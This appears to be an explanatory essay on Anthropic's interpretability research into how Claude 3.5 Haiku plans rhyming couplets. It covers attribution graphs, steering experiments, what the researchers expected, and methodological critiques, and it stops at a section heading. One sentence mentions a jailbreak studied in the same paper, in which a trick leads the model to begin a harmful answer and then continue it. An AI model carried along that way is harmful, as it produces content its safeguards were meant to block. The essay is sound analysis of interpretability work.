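# Researchers' stated expectations and the discovery that a language model plans its rhymes

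## How a language model writes a rhyme, and how its workings were traced

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the trained systems that power chatbots. The field exists because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case traces how the model completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers expected the model to find its rhyme only at the end of the second line, but they found candidate rhyme words already active before that line began.

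The result contradicts what the researchers said they expected. One could read it as a test that a hypothesis failed, or as a discovery that the team happened upon and then followed up. To choose between those readings, one needs to know what the hypotheses were, what each implies about the model's internal workings, and what the researchers' tools could detect.

### One token at a time

A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. To write a line of verse, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

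It is tempting to conclude that such a system cannot look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why this does not follow. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A poet might always pick the rhyme first and then write towards it. A good enough next-token predictor could reproduce that poet's lines one token at a time, with exactly the right frequencies, but its probabilities for the first word would have to reflect which endings are likely. The fact that a model outputs one token at a time therefore doesn't show how it chooses each token.

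The chain rule shows only that such a predictor exists, and Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that training will find it. During training, a model predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in view, so it may learn to rely on those and never learn to look ahead. To show this, they built a small task in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because each later step is obvious from the one before it. Two kinds of network failed to learn the task, including the transformer, the design Claude uses.

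The way a transformer is trained is also a reason to expect it to look ahead to some extent. As it processes a text, it computes a set of internal numbers, its activations, at every token, and the computation at later tokens can use the activations at earlier ones. During training, a wrong prediction late in a line therefore also adjusts the computation earlier in the line. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "pre-caching" for one possible result, in which the model computes something at one token that is useless there but helps later. Their rival explanation is "breadcrumbs", where the information that best predicts the next token happens to be useful further on as well. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another possibility. A transformer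 uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns for use in one place can also appear where it doesn't help predict the next token. Information about a rhyme found early in a line may therefore be there for one of these other reasons, and not because the model is planning.

### Rhyme, sense and two ways to get both

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

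The second line must end in a rhyme for "grab it" and make sense after a line about someone seizing a carrot. "Rabbit" meets both requirements. Only the last word has to rhyme, but the whole line has to make sense, so the earlier words rule out most endings. A careless opening could leave no sensible word that rhymes.

*Improvisation* is the hypothesis that the model writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. *Planning* is the hypothesis that the model represents a candidate last word before writing the line, and that this representation causes both that word and the words leading to it. The planning hypothesis concerns causes within a computation and implies nothing about awareness or intention.

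Planning has two parts, forward and backward, which do not always occur together. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of a later goal word. Backward planning is using that representation to generate the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define both parts in explicitly causal terms, and this stricter version is the useful one here. In forward planning, the early representation causes the later word. In backward planning, it also shapes the intervening words so that they lead to the later word.

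Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with two sentences. The first is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin on reaching the word "Texas", and if removing that representation stopped it from writing "Austin", that would be forward planning. It would not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. In the second sentence, "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun to come. If a representation of "accountant" caused the model to write "an", that would count as backward planning.

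For the couplet, the two hypotheses imply different things at three places in the second line.

| Place | Improvisation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| The line break before the line | Perhaps the sound to match and the topic, but no candidate last word with any effect on the line | One or more candidate last words, such as "rabbit", that affect what follows |
| Mid-line, for instance at "like" | Influence from grammar and from the meaning of the text so far | The same, plus influence from the candidate last word |
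| The last word | Separate paths for sense and for rhyme, which meet here for the first time | A path that runs back to the candidate at the line break |

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, describes improvisation at the last word as parallel paths, one ensuring that the word makes sense and the other ensuring that it rhymes. The entry for improvisation matches this description.

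Evidence from the line break is the easiest to misread. A trace of the rhyming sound there fits both planning and improvisation, since an improviser also needs the sound eventually. Even a trace of the word "rabbit" would not be enough to show planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026)lays out two separate tests. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if the eventual rhyme word can be decoded from the activations there substantially better than from those at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if swapping in the activations from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The line break could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because it may carry information from the rhyme word before it that no later step uses. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2,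 4, 6, whose future tokens are very predictable even though it plans nothing.

The two hypotheses, improvisation and planning, do not cover every possibility. A model might represent "rabbit" from the line break onwards and produce it at the end, without it influencing the words in between. Or it might choose a rhyme halfway through the line. Evidence against improvisation is therefore not necessarily evidence for full planning. Separate evidence is needed that the model works backward from the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

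### From neurons to an attribution graph

Looking for a candidate word at the line break requires a way to identify what the model represents there. Individual neurons are hard to interpret. Each typically responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable stand-in for part of the model, described in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies the case studies.

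A transformer consists of a stack of layers with two main components. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, contain the neurons and process information within each position. The researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLPs. The units of the transcoder are *features*, and training pushes each of them towards responding to one recognisable concept. In symbols, with x_ℓ for the model's activations at layer ℓ:

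a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_ℓ is the list of feature activities at layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. The second line is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output. It is called "cross-layer" because it sums contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token, which makes the active ones easier to interpret.

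The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong. In work on arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5.

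Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. When run by itself, it drifts away from the original. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time, on a test set that left out easy cases. So the researchers make a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns (which positions read from which) and some scaling factors at the values they had in the original model. They also add *error nodes*, which correct the transcoder's errors at each point. The output then matches the original exactly on that one prompt. This doesn't show that the features explain the output, because the error nodes supply everything the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The 30-million-feature transcoder's errors were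 sizeable, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The next step is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of what influenced what on the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

that is, the activity of the source times the weight of its connection to the target. With attention held fixed, these influences simply add up, so a researcher can start from an output word and follow the largest contributions back towards the prompt.

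A short prompt can still produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least for the output, typically reducing the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups, or *supernodes*. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, so the diagrams in the published studies depend partly on human judgement.

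Lindsey and colleagues give a simple example of a finished graph. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A weaker path also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### Why the graph needs a test

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from Claude, the model being studied. The transcoder learned to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLPs, but it may compute them differently. Error nodes have no inputs and no readable meaning, so nothing can be traced back past them. Because attention is fixed, a graph shows which information moved between positions but not why. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature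 marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how far the local replacement model departs from the original by making the same small changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses about the real model.

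Researchers test such a hypothesis by *steering*, which means raising or lowering a feature in the real model and observing the output. To suppress a feature, they typically set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. They can also inject features from another prompt. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" features and put in "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". That is hard to explain if the model wasn't using the "Texas" step. Steering can also be done without a transcoder. Maar and colleagues take the average activations for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract those for lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference at a single token.

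In judging steering results, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method makes certain effects of one feature on another agree with the graph by construction. They also usually tried several layers and kept the one where the intervention worked best, which tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. However, they fixed their labels and groupings before measuring what the interventions did.

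Suppressing a candidate word such as "rabbit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, tests how it composes the couplet. If the model improvises, this should make little difference, because its later choices don't depend on a candidate at that point. If it plans forward, the line should end in a different word. If it also plans backward, earlier words should change too, with "like a starving" replaced by words that suit the new ending.

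## What the researchers expected, and how we know

The Anthropic researchers say they initially expected the model to improvise its rhymes. They have described this expectation several times in slightly different words, and the differences affect what kind of result the couplet produced.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the expectation twice in the paper, and Anthropic describes it twice in the plain-language post published the same day, 27 March 2025. Perrigo paraphrases it in *Time*'s *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, and also quotes Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the research, on the aims of interpretability but not on what the team expected of the couplet. Joshua Batson, the paper's corresponding author, discussed the finding in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* and, at more length, in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025),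 an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem? Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of the methods paper, discussed it in *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast.

| Who | When | Wording | State of mind it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, on the couplet | 27 March 2025 | "initially hypothesized that we'd observe improvisation" | A prediction |
| Lindsey and colleagues, in their discussion | 27 March 2025 | "looking for evidence of the improvisation strategy" | A direction of search |
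| Anthropic, on the couplet | 27 March 2025 | "Our guess" | A belief, held with unknown confidence |
| Anthropic, in its introduction | 27 March 2025 | "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" | An aim |
| Perrigo | On the papers' release | The team "had expected" word-by-word writing | A prediction, in a reporter's words |
| Batson, to VentureBeat | After the research | "would have guessed" that the model thinks ahead in various contexts | A general belief in the opposite direction |
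| Batson, on What's Your Problem? | 12 June 2025 | "completely wrong" | A personal hunch that failed |
| Ameisen, on Latent Space | After the papers' release | "had no idea it was planning" | No expectation of planning |

### Looking, guessing and setting out to show

The phrases "initially hypothesized" and "our guess" mean that the team thought improvisation was the more likely answer. Looking for evidence of improvisation would not show this by itself, since a researcher might start there only because it is the simpler of the two strategies. Anthropic also explains how this guess led to a prediction that could be tested with an attribution graph. The team supposed that the model wrote word by word, and therefore expected to see parallel paths for sense and rhyme.

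"Set out to show" suggests instead that the team was confident enough to want to demonstrate that the model doesn't plan. Their tools were poorly suited to demonstrating an absence. Lindsey and colleagues list questions of the form "why does the model not do X?" among those their method handles badly, because a graph leaves out inactive features and the reasons they are inactive. Two clear paths meeting at "rabbit" would have been good evidence that the model improvised that couplet, but they would not have ruled out a plan that the transcoder had failed to capture. The phrase comes from an introduction for general readers and is probably the loosest of these wordings, so the paper is the better guide to what the team was doing.

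The looser wording does raise a question about timing, though. To set out to show that a model doesn't plan, researchers must already have considered that it might. Yet Lindsey and colleagues write that they "did not conjecture that we would find planning features until we saw them". Both statements can be true if the team had thought planning was possible but didn't expect to see it. Planning may also have become a serious idea only once the features turned up, in which case the post's account is neater than what happened. The paper defines improvisation and planning side by side before it gives any result, but that is a choice about exposition and doesn't show when anyone first had either idea.

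The two texts also differ slightly on what improvisation would involve. In the paper, a purely improvising model writes the start of the line "without regard for the need to rhyme at the end", while in the post it writes "without much forethought". The post's wording allows for a model that keeps its options open, for example by heading towards a phrase that could end in any of several nouns, without representing a particular last word. Such a model would be neither purely improvising by the paper's definition nor planning. A graph could therefore have contradicted the paper's version of the guess and still been compatible with the post's.

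### Whose expectation it was

The paper has 27 authors and uses "we" throughout, but on What's Your Problem? Batson presented the hunch as his own. He had thought the model would "just continue talking along and then at the very end try to rhyme". Then someone on his team looked into it and found that the model was cleverer than Batson had anticipated. Fast Company Middle East also quotes him as crediting "someone on my team" with finding the early activity, so the hunch and the discovery apparently came from different people. Batson doesn't name the colleague in either interview or mention what the colleague had expected.

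Ameisen's remarks on Latent Space are weaker evidence of a prediction, because he could have had "no idea" that a model was planning without having any opinion on the matter. He did call the result "a pretty big update" for himself. He explained that, before it, one could imagine a model doing everything it does by being very good at predicting the next token, with no internal representation of where the text was going. He said it "wasn't a given" that a model would have such a representation. He seems to have regarded the question as open and leaned towards no. He also mentioned a smaller surprise, which was how many features there were for the sounds of words.

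Batson's comment to VentureBeat is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. He said he would have guessed, before the research, that the model thinks ahead in various contexts, yet he also said that planning in a poem proved him completely wrong. The two remarks may be about different things, since a person can believe that language models look ahead in some settings and still bet that a particular model will improvise a particular couplet. But this doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because on the podcast Batson also gave a general reason for his mistake. He said he had perhaps still been "a little bit stuck" in thinking of models as working one word at a time.

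People also tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to the truth than they were. That could explain the remark to VentureBeat, which makes Batson's earlier view sound closer to the result, but not the other statements, which all make the speakers' earlier views sound further from it. The safest reading is that Batson had a specific hunch about rhyme and no settled view about planning in general.

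### No record from before the result

All of these statements date from the day of publication or later, a weakness that Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed in advance, and say that their "subjective answer is yes", but that they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison". Preregistering a hypothesis means recording it, along with the measures and decision rules, in a dated document before seeing the data.

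The word "formally" matters because the researchers may have recorded their expectation informally, such as in a message to a colleague or a research log. A dated note would show that the expectation came before the result, but it would show how strongly the team held it only if someone had also written down a probability or said what result would change their mind. Without such a record, outsiders have to rely on the researchers' memory and honesty.

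There are reasons to be a little wary of both. The sentence about looking for improvisation comes from a part of the paper that argues for open-ended tools over testing hypotheses chosen in advance, and each surprise supports that argument. Having been wrong also makes a good story on a podcast. Batson and Ameisen worked on the paper together and had presumably discussed the result many times before anyone interviewed them, so their accounts are not independent.

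Still, the account is probably true in outline. The paper describes the circuit that the team expected, in which "rhyming features and semantic features constructively interfere to promote 'rabbit'", which is more specific than a general claim of surprise. Lindsey and colleagues also write that they had expected some of their other results. They had expected the broad outline of the jailbreak they studied, in which a trick gets the model to begin a harmful answer and its own momentum carries it on. They had also expected features for famous people to suppress the features for unknown names. Researchers who wanted to exaggerate their surprise could have left those admissions out.

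### Why improvisation was a plausible guess

The usual reason for expecting improvisation is that language models learn by predicting the next token. Lindsey and colleagues also give this reason, though impersonally, writing that "one might think" a model trained this way would improvise. The chain rule shows that this argument is weak.

Batson was guessing by analogy. He told What's Your Problem? that models often seem to do two or three things at once, which all contribute to the answer in what he called "a majority rule situation". His example was addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. A poem has to both make sense and rhyme, so he expected two paths there too. Researchers had found the addition mechanism in the same model with the same tools. Lindsey and colleagues'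 wider findings also supported the analogy, since almost every prompt they investigated had several paths working in parallel.

The mechanism Batson had in mind could work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each path gives every possible last word *w* a score, and that the model adds the two scores. A language model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so that

P(w) ∝ exp(sense(w) + rhyme(w)) = exp(sense(w)) × exp(rhyme(w))

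Suppose that, after "His hunger was like a starving", "wolf" scores 2 for sense and 0 for rhyme, "habit" scores 0 for sense and 2 for rhyme, and "rabbit" scores 1.5 for each. "Rabbit" doesn't score highest for either sense or rhyme, but its total of 3 beats the others' 2, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as either. The two sets of features interfere constructively in that their scores add up to favour a word that fits both. The model can produce the rhyme this way without planning, provided that the line has already reached a point where some rhyming word makes sense.

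Ordinary association might be enough to meet that proviso, though this is where improvisation looks weakest. In the text that a model learns from, carrots and hunger often appear near rabbits. A model could follow those associations into a phrase about a starving animal without representing the word "rabbit" along the way, and "rabbit" would then fit when the line needed a rhyme. Good rhymes in a model's poems were therefore never strong evidence of planning.

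Batson also mentioned that the model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, which he had thought of as "a little dumber" than the company's best. Research from 2024 gave some reason to think this would matter. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Wu, Morris and Levine found no evidence that small language models plan for future tokens, and tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also shown that a transformer could fail to learn even a simple task whose first step required looking ahead.

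### Signs of looking ahead before March 2025

There was also evidence for planning in language models, most of which Lindsey and colleagues review in their paper. They call it "relatively limited", which is fair, but it wasn't negligible. *Future Lens* (2023) had shown that a model's internal state at one token sometimes contains information about later tokens. Researchers could extract this information with a simple linear method and could also intervene on it. Other work had found that the activations at the line breaks between paragraphs carry information about the topics of later paragraphs.

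In hindsight, the finding about paragraph breaks looks like the closest precedent, because the features for "rabbit" also appeared at a line break. Earlier studies had found that models store information at other tokens that seem to have little content of their own, such as sentiment at commas and time at the full stops that follow news headlines. Someone who had these results in mind might well have thought to check the line break in a couplet. But the results didn't contradict the team's guess, because a topic is much less specific than a word, and a model that carries a poem's topic forward to the next line could still choose its rhyme at the last moment.

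The evidence from games was stronger on causation but less closely related to poetry. Jenner and colleagues had studied a neural network that plays chess and found that it represents good future moves, and that these representations influence its current move. Other researchers had found that networks learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Looking ahead obviously helps in both games, but it was less clear that it would help as much in predicting text.

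After the result was known, Ameisen gave a reason on Latent Space to expect planning in rhymed verse, one that doesn't depend on an experiment. He thought that planning in poems probably already exists after pretraining, when a model learns only to predict text, and doesn't come only from the later training that turns it into an assistant. He reasoned that planning helps to predict poems. If a line is going to end in "rabbit", it will probably begin with something that sets up a rabbit.

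The argument can be put in terms of probability. Write *e* for a possible last word of the line. Then

P(next word | text so far) = Σₑ P(e | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, e)

The formula holds for any text, but a model doesn't have to calculate its predictions this way. In most prose, doing so would be impractical because a sentence could end in thousands of ways. After "grab it", only a few endings both rhyme and suit a carrot, so keeping track of them takes little computation, and each one strongly affects which words are likely to come before it. For example, "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". Anyone could therefore have worked out before March 2025 that a rhyming couplet is one of the likelier places to find a language model planning.

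Improvisation was still a reasonable first guess. The team had already seen a plausible mechanism for it in arithmetic, and there was little direct evidence that language models plan. But the evidence didn't justify much confidence in that guess. Signs of looking ahead seemed to increase with model size, and a lightweight commercial model is not necessarily small by the standards of academic experiments. The team's reference list doesn't show how much of this they had considered beforehand, since researchers often write their review of earlier work after they have their results. Perrigo wrote that the finding went against conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters", and that qualification is right, because a well-informed researcher in early 2025 could reasonably have expected either result.

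## What the experiments found, and in what order

Lindsey and colleagues present the poem study as a graph, a series of interventions and then one more graph, with each later step taking up something the previous one left open. They give no dates, so this section follows the paper's order, though the team may not have worked strictly in that order. They must, however, have found the "rabbit" feature at the line break before suppressing it there. The first step was probably quick, since the team reports that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing can take longer.

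### Tracing back from "rabbit"

The team started with the finished couplet, which either improvisation or planning could explain, and computed a graph for its last word. The graph should show separate paths for sense and rhyme if the model had improvised, or a path back to the line break if it had planned.

The path to the output "rabbit" ran back to the line break. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, fed into a group of features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". These fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

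The features for "rabbit" and "habit" seem to be the ordinary features for those words, the same ones that are active when the model processes text about rabbits or habits. The researchers could therefore interpret them from unrelated texts, without inventing a "planning" label to suit the poem. But because the first line mentions a carrot, an active "rabbit" feature might mean only that the text is related to rabbits. The "habit" feature is harder to explain that way, since carrots don't suggest habits. The obvious reason for it to be active is that "habit" rhymes with "grab it".

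The full graph was messier than this outline. It also contained groups of features promoting words with an "ab" sound, to match "grab". Another feature, late in the model, became active just before "rabbit" and made that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

This result already fit poorly with improvisation. But the graph described only the replacement model, and Claude itself might not have used the candidates. The graph also covered only the last word, so it didn't show whether the candidates influenced the words before it, "like a starving".

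### Changing the candidates

Next, the team steered the real model at the line break. They kept the text fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded what the model wrote after that. Suppressing a candidate rhyme should change the ending only if the model was planning.

The middle column below shows the results Lindsey and colleagues report. The right-hand column comes from a later experiment in which the model wrote the whole second line from scratch.

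| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a new second line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% | it 30%, then gift, bit, hit, lift and swift at 1% each |
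| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model almost always wrote "habit", although a starving habit makes little sense. It is tempting to say that the model had fallen back on its second plan, but the numbers don't require that. "Habit" already had all of the probability that "rabbit" didn't:

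P(habit | not rabbit) = 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1

Removing "rabbit" by any means would therefore have left "habit" near 100%. The evidence against improvisation is that changing a word feature at the line break, six words earlier, could remove "rabbit" at all.

Changing the rhyme sound did less to distinguish the hypotheses. With the "it" rhyme suppressed, the model chose animals that could plausibly be starving but don't rhyme. With an "ee" rhyme in its place, it chose a chimpanzee, a flea or a monkey. A planning model would do this, but an improvising one might too, since it also needs the sound from the first line and could retrieve it from the line break.

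Suppressing both candidates didn't completely stop the model from rhyming. "Crab, it" is a strained but real rhyme for "grab it", and "bandit" comes close. Perhaps the model had other candidates that the transcoder didn't capture, or perhaps it can also find a rhyme at the last moment when its plan fails, in which case it can plan and improvise in the same line.

### How hard the team pushed

The team usually set the suppressed features to minus ten times their baseline level, and to minus fifteen times when injecting "green" into the fixed line. This removes "rabbit" from the computation and also pushes the model strongly away from the word. The results therefore show that the line break can influence the ending, but not how much of the original 81% depended on it. Setting the feature to zero would come closer to measuring that, but Lindsey and colleagues report no such test for the couplet.

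Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They say that setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. They may be right, but the feature may also normally matter less than the graph suggests, and a reader can't easily tell the two explanations apart.

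The method also determines some of the results in advance. A feature in the cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers and compute what the altered feature would contribute to each. They then hold the MLP outputs in that range at those values and let the model run normally after that range. Ameisen and colleagues call this *constrained patching*. It prevents indirect effects within the range, so any effect one feature has on another there must be the direct effect that the graph already describes.

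If a graph has a chain in which A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The real test is whether C and the word also change. In the couplet, A is the rhyme features and B is the features for the candidate words. When the team suppressed the "it" rhyme, the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of their normal activity. The method may have produced most of that drop, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. The switch to "jaguar" was a real result, because nothing in the method forced the model to change its output.

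Interventions on outputs sometimes fail. In another case study, on how the model recognises names, the graph suggested that activating a feature for unknown names would make the model decline to answer, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say such failures were uncommon, but even one shows that the outcome wasn't certain in advance.

The team fixed its labels and groupings in advance and tried to run validation experiments only after picking a case as interesting. Choosing cases first guards against cherry-picking, deliberate or not, in which researchers steer features in dozens of cases and write up only the ones that respond. The researchers could still adjust the steering strengths and the choice of layer after seeing what worked.

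### Moving the intervention along the text

The team then tested whether the line break was special. They repeated the intervention at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", and each time measured the probability that the model would write "green". The "green" feature came from a separate poem, where it had played the same role as "rabbit" did here, so the team must have traced at least one other poem by then.

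The intervention had an effect only at the line break. The planning hypothesis predicted this, since the graph showed the candidate words only there. If the model were improvising, choosing its rhyme at the last word, it should have been easiest to influence near that word. Testing other tokens also served as a control, because they should have worked too if injecting "green" simply made the word more likely wherever the team did it.

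The comparison is less even than it looks. At the line break, the intervention removed two active candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and added "green". At any other token, there were no active candidates to remove, so the intervention only added "green" and left "rabbit" and "habit" in place at the line break. "Green" therefore succeeded only at the token where the old candidates were also removed. A fairer version would suppress the old candidates at the line break every time and vary only where "green" is added.

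Éric Jacopin, who tried to repeat the result on small open models, points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that the location result rests on one poem and one hand-picked feature, and that Lindsey and colleagues give no baseline probability. The missing baseline matters least, because without steering, "rabbit" and "habit" took up practically all the probability, so "green" must have started close to zero. The choice of feature is a bigger worry, because in one of Jacopin's tests, replacing the injected feature changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times.

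The original paper does not give the steering strength for its location sweep. This matters because an effect that appears at only one token at a moderate strength might appear at several at a higher one. Jacopin says the paper documents no steering strength at all, but the figures for the other interventions on the couplet do give the steering factors.

### The word "like"

The experiments so far concerned only the line's ending. To find out whether the model also chose earlier words to lead up to "rabbit", the team computed a second graph for "like", the fourth word of the line.

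The same "rabbit" features also fed into a group of features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a", and these promoted "like". Lindsey and colleagues say that even if they had guessed that a planned word influences the rest of the line, they would not have guessed this route. So the hypothesis came from the graph, and the team then tested it by suppressing "rabbit" and letting the model continue from "His hunger was". The model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

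This change is evidence for backward planning specifically, which the earlier experiments could not provide because they held those words fixed. The model found words that suited its new ending, and "a powerful habit" makes a better line than "like a starving habit".

The "rabbit" features are ordinary word features, so suppressing them might steer the model away from animals in general. It would then drop "like a starving" because the phrase suits an animal. This rival explanation accounts for the loss of the comparison, but less easily for the arrival of a phrase that leads so naturally to "habit". A sample line from the next experiment is also evidence against it. With "rabbit" suppressed in the same way, the model wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it", so it could still write about a rabbit, though it no longer tended to end the line with one. This is only one printed example, and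 counting the rabbits elsewhere in the lines would give much better evidence.

### Rewriting the whole line

The "like" experiment changed one continuation of one half-written line. To see whether the candidates affect the structure of a whole line, the team repeated its interventions at the line break and let the model write everything after it. They drew 500 samples for each experiment, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

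The starving rabbit example is complicated even without steering, because only 22% of the lines ended in "rabbit". Another 34% ended in "habit" and 34% in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". The team's two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", therefore account for 56% of the endings. Lindsey and colleagues describe no planned-word feature for "it", so their experiments don't show how the model arrives at those lines. It may have planned them too, but "it" is such an easy word to end on that a model could reach "have it" or "stab it" with very little foresight.

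Suppressing "rabbit" reduced it from 22% of endings to 2%, or from about 110 lines to about 10. If this had done nothing except remove one option, the others should have grown in proportion:

0.34 / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.44

"It" rose to exactly 44%. "Habit", which should have risen by the same amount, fell to 26%. With 500 samples, a percentage of this size has a standard error of about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The remaining probability was spread over rarer endings. The "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal activity, which makes the fall even odder. The intervention clearly controlled whether the line ended in "rabbit", but the model didn't simply switch to the next candidate, as it had seemed to when the line was fixed.

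Injecting "green" gave the most dramatic result. An improvising model should have kept ending its lines with rhymes for "grab it", but 73% of the lines ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme with it. Many read naturally, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". Earlier, with the line fixed through "starving", a stronger injection had produced "green" only 41% of the time (the sum of three endings listed in the table), and the model had needed an awkward "gremlin" or "rat's" to reach it. The injection seems to work better when the model can build the line around the word, as backward planning implies.

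However, a new line also gives "green" more places to appear, as in the middle of "debating whether it was green or red". If the injection just made "green" more likely throughout, some lines would end on it because it happened to complete a phrase. Lindsey and colleagues report how often the lines ended in "green" but not how often they contained it elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much of the 73% this explains. It probably doesn't explain most of it, given how consistently the word came last.

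Suppressing both candidates and injecting nothing also had a side effect. All six printed examples start with a lower-case word beginning with "de", such as "delighted", "debating" or "delicious", while the unsteered examples start with a variety of capitalized words. The model predicts the first word of the line from the line break, so a strong intervention there can disturb the opening directly. Some of the changes to the lines may therefore come from the strength of the intervention rather than from a new plan.

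### Twenty-five other poems

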